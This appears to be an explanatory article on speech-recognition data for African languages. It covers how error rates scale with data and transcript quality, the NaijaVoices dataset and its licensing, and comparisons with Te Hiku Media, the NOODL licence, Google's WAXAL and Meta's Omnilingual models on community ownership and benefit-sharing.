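In Kinyarwanda, the first 50 hours of speech removed nearly three-quarters of the errors, and the next 1,350 hours lowered the error rate by only another five percentage points. In 2026 CLEAR Global combined these results with others and estimated that each doubling of the data cuts the error rate by 19.2%, which means that halving the errors takes nearly ten times as much speech. CLEAR Global stresses that the figure is only illustrative. In Kinyarwanda, each doubling after the first 50 hours cut the error rate by only about 11%.

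Recorded speech is less useful for training when its transcripts are bad. CLEAR Global reports that a model trained on about 140 hours of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, barely improved as the data grew, and its error rate never fell below 25%. Some of the recordings had no transcript, and others had transcripts with inconsistent spelling or unexplained tags. Akera and colleagues examined a different Kikuyu model and linked 38.6% of its worst results to noisy or unclear reference transcripts. In those cases, the model may have been right. These findings are the best indirect support for the NaijaVoices method, since its reviewers and facilitators were there to prevent such faults. But careful checking doesn't require community participation, since a commercial contractor could do it too.

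The choice of model can matter as much as the amount of data. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025) trained four models on the same 200 hours of Luganda. Whisper had an error rate of about 20%, while the other three had error rates of 40% or more.

Fon is an even clearer example. In *From Speech to Text Corpora*, Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026) reached a word error rate of 9.48%, compared with the 42.5% that Dossou and Emezue had reported. Both teams trained on about 8,200 clips of read Fon speech, so little of the improvement came from new recordings. The main change was that the 2026 team started from a model already trained on many other languages. However, the test sets differ, and the Fon speakers had read only about 1,500 different phrases, so some phrases may occur in both training and testing.

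The same Fon model did much worse on YouTube videos. Native speakers gave its transcripts an average of 36.5 out of 100 and found only a fifth acceptable. It often got the tones wrong even when its confidence scores were high. Training on twelve hours of carefully read speech had been enough for the model to transcribe similar recordings, but not videos with music, background noise and people who switch into French.

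NaijaVoices has about 600 hours of speech per language, well past the point where more of the same kind brings large gains. Its main gap is unscripted speech, because everyone in it is reading aloud. By contrast, three-quarters of the Kenyan recordings are unscripted. People answer questions or describe pictures in their own words, so the recordings include the hesitations and mixed languages of ordinary talk.

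### Later work with NaijaVoices

DeRenzi and colleagues tested whether artificial speech could replace some of the real recordings. They had a language model write Hausa sentences and speech software read them aloud, at under 1% of the cost of recording people. A recogniser trained on 250 real and 250 artificial hours matched one trained on 500 real hours, so half the real Hausa recordings might have been enough. But the artificial voices were all male, because the speech software had learned from men reading the Bible. Sentences from a language model also lack the local knowledge that the NaijaVoices writers were there to supply.

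Ogun, a co-author of the NaijaVoices paper, built the strongest system so far that draws heavily on the dataset. The dataset supplied about nine-tenths of the transcribed Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba speech he used. He also gathered about 10,000 hours of radio, podcasts and other audio without transcripts, transcribed it with existing models, and trained a new 600-million-parameter model on the combined material. On FLEURS, its error rates were 24.4% in Hausa, 33.9% in Igbo and 39.9% in Yoruba. Its average of 32.7% beat the larger MMS model's 41.2%, but Ogun had also trained on FLEURS's own training recordings, so the test was not entirely independent. He warns that systems built on read speech often perform worse in real conversation, and suspects that frequent switching between Igbo and English or Pidgin hurt his Igbo results.

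Lanfrica and NaijaVoices have since worked on smaller languages with support from Meta. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which presents Meta's speech recognition models for more than 1,600 languages, credits their initiative with new datasets for 11 African languages, including Igala, Nupe and Urhobo in Nigeria and Serer in Senegal.

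## Who controls language data and who profits from it

In 2022, Emezue was worried about big technology companies, which include Meta. He told AIhub that communities make a dataset and "dump it somewhere in the name of public domain", and that a big technology company then trains a model on it and releases a product the community has to pay for. He said this was already happening and would continue. Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, makes the same complaint in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*.

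Emezue's remedy is data governance, which he defines as letting the people who contribute data decide how others use it. Lanfrica's catalogue is compatible with this, since it only links to data and the owner's licence still applies. Fair payment alone doesn't give contributors this control, because a company could pay speakers well and still use their recordings for something they would have refused, such as monitoring phone calls.

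### What the Māori example involved

Emezue cited the Māori as a community that had taken "decisive action", saying they had refused to make their work open source because of this problem. His description best fits Te Hiku Media, a radio and technology organisation that belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand. It recorded elders and other fluent speakers for decades. Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so it built its own speech recognition tool with a grant it won in 2018.

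*He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) largely confirms what Emezue said. Te Hiku Media does not release Māori data openly. It considers requests for access under *tikanga*, or Māori custom, and its licence describes it as the guardian of the data rather than the owner. Any benefit from the data must go back to the people it came from.

This is one organisation's policy, and other Māori groups may choose differently. Te Hiku Media's reasons go beyond the price of a product. It also argues that open-source technology mostly helps people who have the resources to use it, which many Indigenous people lack because of colonisation. But it does not want to withhold everything. The article warns that withholding knowledge can keep it from a community's own people, and that data "cannot be kept as a relic in a museum".

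Te Hiku Media also restricts how others use its tools. According to Kukutai (2024), the licence for one of its programming interfaces prohibits using it for surveillance, tracking or building Māori language collections.

But an organisation that withholds its own recordings can't stop a company from finding others elsewhere. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that OpenAI had trained its Whisper speech model on 1,381 hours of Māori from the web. Te Hiku Media's archive is smaller, with around 1,000 hours of Māori speakers, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*.

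### The NaijaVoices licence and small grants

NaijaVoices is more open than Te Hiku Media. Its main dataset has a standard Creative Commons licence, CC BY-NC-SA 4.0, which lets people use and share the data non-commercially if they credit the source and release any adapted version on the same terms. Users must register in a tier that matches their purpose before they can open the files. Researchers pay nothing, and companies can get waivers for commercial use through membership tiers.

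The later datasets have more detailed rules. In 2025 NaijaVoices gave small grants for recording heritage languages, and Gamaniel Adeyemi used one to record Gbagyi, a language spoken mainly in Nigeria. *Future-proofing Gbagyi* (2025) contains 7 hours 52 minutes of speech from 12 people in Chafuyi, Abuja, who each made 30 recordings. Four of the 12 are aged 30 or over, a much larger share than in the main dataset. The transcripts keep repetitions and hesitations, so the recordings seem closer to everyday speech than sentences read from a screen.

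Anyone who wants to use the Gbagyi recordings commercially must ask NaijaVoices for a waiver. Users may not identify the speakers, clone their voices or use the data for surveillance, hate speech or election propaganda. They also may not sell a substantially similar dataset.

The ban on cloning is hard to apply to synthetic speech. Each Gbagyi speaker provided about 39 minutes of audio, and a synthetic voice trained on so few people may sound like one of them even if nobody intended this. The bans on cloning and surveillance are also additions to the Creative Commons licence, which mentions neither and allows people to pass on copies. It is unclear whether the bans would bind someone who received the recordings second-hand.

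Other recent NaijaVoices datasets are smaller. *Speech Data Collection for The Nupe Language* has 2 hours 40 minutes of speech from eight speakers, and *Atyap Afwan_* (2025) has a little over an hour of Tyap from ten. Mozilla Data Collective's *NaijaVoices (Lanfrica Labs)* lists six datasets in all, under the same licence. One is biblical text read aloud in Ehugbo, the kind of material the main project hired writers to avoid.

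### What has reached the contributors?

NaijaVoices has not published how much it earns from waivers or how much of that money reached speakers. Emezue and colleagues thank the Lacuna Fund for funding the dataset, but they don't say what anyone was paid or whether the "voice donors" received anything. The documented benefits are paid work for some people, co-author credit for the NaijaVoices community, and the later grants. Commercial agreements are also supposed to support the communities, but no such support has been documented.

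Even a successful licensing business might bring individual speakers very little. If NaijaVoices earned $1 million from waivers and divided it equally among its 5,455 speakers, each would get about $183. Spending the money on new recordings, training or local software would probably achieve more, but someone would have to decide how to spend it on the speakers' behalf. NaijaVoices is the steward of the Gbagyi recordings and grants the waivers, and the published terms give the 12 speakers neither a vote nor a fixed share.

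Payment at the time of recording is more certain than a share of later licence income. The *NaijaS2ST* team paid its speakers only $15 each, but they did not have to wait for a company to buy a licence. A project could pay each speaker a fee and also give the community a share of later income.

### NOODL and WAXAL

Okorie and Melissa Omino, who directs a law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), whose terms depend on where the user is. They launched it in Dakar in September 2024. The name comes from an Igbo phrase for raising or developing a community.

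*NOODL*, from Omino's centre, CIPIT, lets users in developing countries use, change and share a dataset freely, provided that they keep the same licence and keep the data within developing countries. Users elsewhere must give the dataset's African creators royalties or another benefit, such as access to computers or training.

In *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data*, Omino illustrates the second group with a "multi-million dollar tech company". The legal test is cruder and depends on the user's country. In *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, Tarkowski (2026) notes that NOODL has no general restriction on commercial use and counts as developing every country that the World Bank does not class as high-income. A small charity in Portugal would therefore owe a benefit, while a large AI company in China would not. The South African lab Lelapa AI has written a variant, the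 Esethu licence, that separates Africa from the rest of the world, which closes this gap.

Google took the opposite approach with WAXAL, a speech dataset that it funded and helped African organisations to collect. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 14,100 hours of speech in 27 languages, with about 2,340 hours transcribed for training speech recognisers. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* gives smaller figures of 21 languages and over 11,000 hours. Partners such as Makerere University in Uganda and the University of Ghana led the collection and "retained full ownership" of the data, and everyone agreed to release it openly.

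The partners own the recordings but have limited control over them. They can use the recordings, take credit for them and also offer them on other terms, but they can't charge or refuse a company that accepts the open licence. The owners are universities and other organisations, not the people who were recorded.

The three arrangements treat the same users very differently:

| User | NaijaVoices | NOODL | WAXAL |
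|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian start-up selling an app | Needs a waiver | Free | Free |
| Canadian university doing research | Free | Must provide a benefit | Free |
| Large US company building a product | Needs a waiver | Must provide a benefit | Free |
| Large Chinese company building a product | Needs a waiver | Free | Free |

NOODL has been used the least. When Tarkowski wrote in April 2026, it covered one dataset, of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. Mozilla commissioned his analysis and had also supported the licence, but he acknowledges that the benefit-sharing rules are unfinished and that enforcement is doubtful. The Dholuo project involved its contributors more directly than NaijaVoices is known to have done. People who had helped create the dataset held workshops to discuss how to share it, and they chose the licence.

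### Meta's Omnilingual project

Meta released its Omnilingual speech recognition models in November 2025. They support more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no earlier model had supported. Speakers of other languages can get a rough transcription by giving one of the models a few transcribed recordings. According to the *Omnilingual ASR* announcement, the largest version has a character error rate below 10% in 78% of the supported languages.

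A speech recognition model can have a low character error rate and still get many words wrong, since one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. When Diack and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's older MMS model on WAXAL, it got about 12% of characters and 42% of words wrong. So in some of the languages that Meta counts as successes, users may still have to correct a good part of each sentence.

Meta's support for Lanfrica and NaijaVoices included funding, but the *Omnilingual ASR* paper doesn't give the amount. The paper lists the original NaijaVoices recordings among the "existing open-source datasets" used to train Meta's models. Those recordings are free only for non-commercial use, but Meta released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Meta may have had permission through the partnership, but neither its announcement nor the paper's account of its data sources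 mentions a waiver.

This only partly matches what Emezue feared. Meta trained on community data but gave the resulting models away, so speakers of Igbo or Hausa don't have to pay for them. A Nigerian start-up that couldn't afford a NaijaVoices waiver could build on Meta's models instead. But a company anywhere can now sell a service that benefits from the recordings without asking NaijaVoices. If Meta did agree terms with NaijaVoices, publishing them would show what the community got in return.

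Meta also commissioned its own recordings, which VentureBeat's *Meta returns to open source AI with Omnilingual ASR models that can* puts at 3,350 hours in 348 languages. Local organisations recruited and paid the speakers, and Meta released the recordings under a licence that requires only credit. Working at that scale led to mistakes that local knowledge could catch. Meta had a second contractor check the language labels for 206 languages, and the contractor found wrong labels in 20.

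### Who can own or speak for a language?

"Community ownership" has no obvious legal meaning. Omino points out that a recording is a copyrighted work and whoever makes it owns the copyright. A researcher who records a village elder may therefore own the recording, and the elder may have no right to license it. For a community to control its data, the rights have to go to an organization that can sign contracts and refuse requests.

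Te Hiku Media is such a body, and it belongs to particular tribes. An organisation for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba would have a harder task. NaijaVoices recorded 5,455 speakers, about one in 32,000 of the Nigerians whose primary language is one of the three. It can reasonably claim to act for those speakers, but its claim to act for everyone else who speaks the languages is weaker.

Chenai Chair of Masakhane's African Languages Hub told the AI Now Institute that her colleagues often ask who owns a language and who can give permission, and that she has no answer. She has seen younger people want to record their language to feel closer to their families while older relatives refused. She suggests involving officially recognised language councils and village heads, and thinks recording should not happen if a community says no. This could work for a small language in one district, but no village head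 could give or refuse permission for the tens of millions of people who speak Hausa.

Chair also worries that better language data would help states and companies listen in on people. Sharing revenue would not solve that problem, and this is the best argument for bans like those on the Gbagyi recordings.

### Restricted or open release

Non-commercial terms can hurt the local businesses that Emezue wants to encourage. A two-person company in Lagos needs a waiver just as Google does, but is less likely to have lawyers to arrange one. NaijaVoices could reply that its tiers allow for different terms, and it could make the waiver free for small Nigerian companies. NOODL already does this for commercial users in developing countries.

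Tarkowski defends unequal terms by arguing that equal ones favour whoever has the most computing power and money. A large company can quickly turn an open dataset into a product and take the market before local developers have used the data. Some open-data advocates object that NOODL closes off a shared resource. Tarkowski replies that the licence still gives standard permissions in advance and requires people to share adapted versions. That is true for users in developing countries, but for everyone else the licence is much closer to a negotiated contract.

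Any restricted licence is hard to enforce because outsiders can rarely prove which recordings went into a finished model. Meta's use of NaijaVoices is public because Meta listed it, but a less open company could have said nothing. Registration at least gives NaijaVoices a record of who asked for the files, and a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit has a reason to buy a waiver. But a ban on surveillance does little if a government can get similar software from someone else.

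The case for open release is that more people can use the data sooner. Fine-tuning on WAXAL cut the average word error rate of a large Whisper model from 122.5% to 51.2%, and anyone can repeat or improve on that work. The *WaxalNet* team published its own fine-tuning results about four months after the WAXAL paper, with computing power from two outside organisations and help from native speakers from Carnegie Mellon University's Africa campus. Meta's researchers add that delay does harm, because young people may switch to a dominant language if their own doesn't work with their devices.

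Ogun built his Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba speech recogniser largely on NaijaVoices, so the dataset's restrictive licence has not stopped research. The licence may slow commercial use, but there are no published counts of products built on either dataset to show by how much.

The value of a waiver also depends on what companies can get for free. WAXAL's Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba recordings are studio speech for building synthetic voices, and that part of the collection averages about 16 hours per language. NaijaVoices has around 600 hours for each of the three, so companies still have a reason to ask for it. That reason will weaken if someone openly releases a similar amount of speech, or if models come to need much less.
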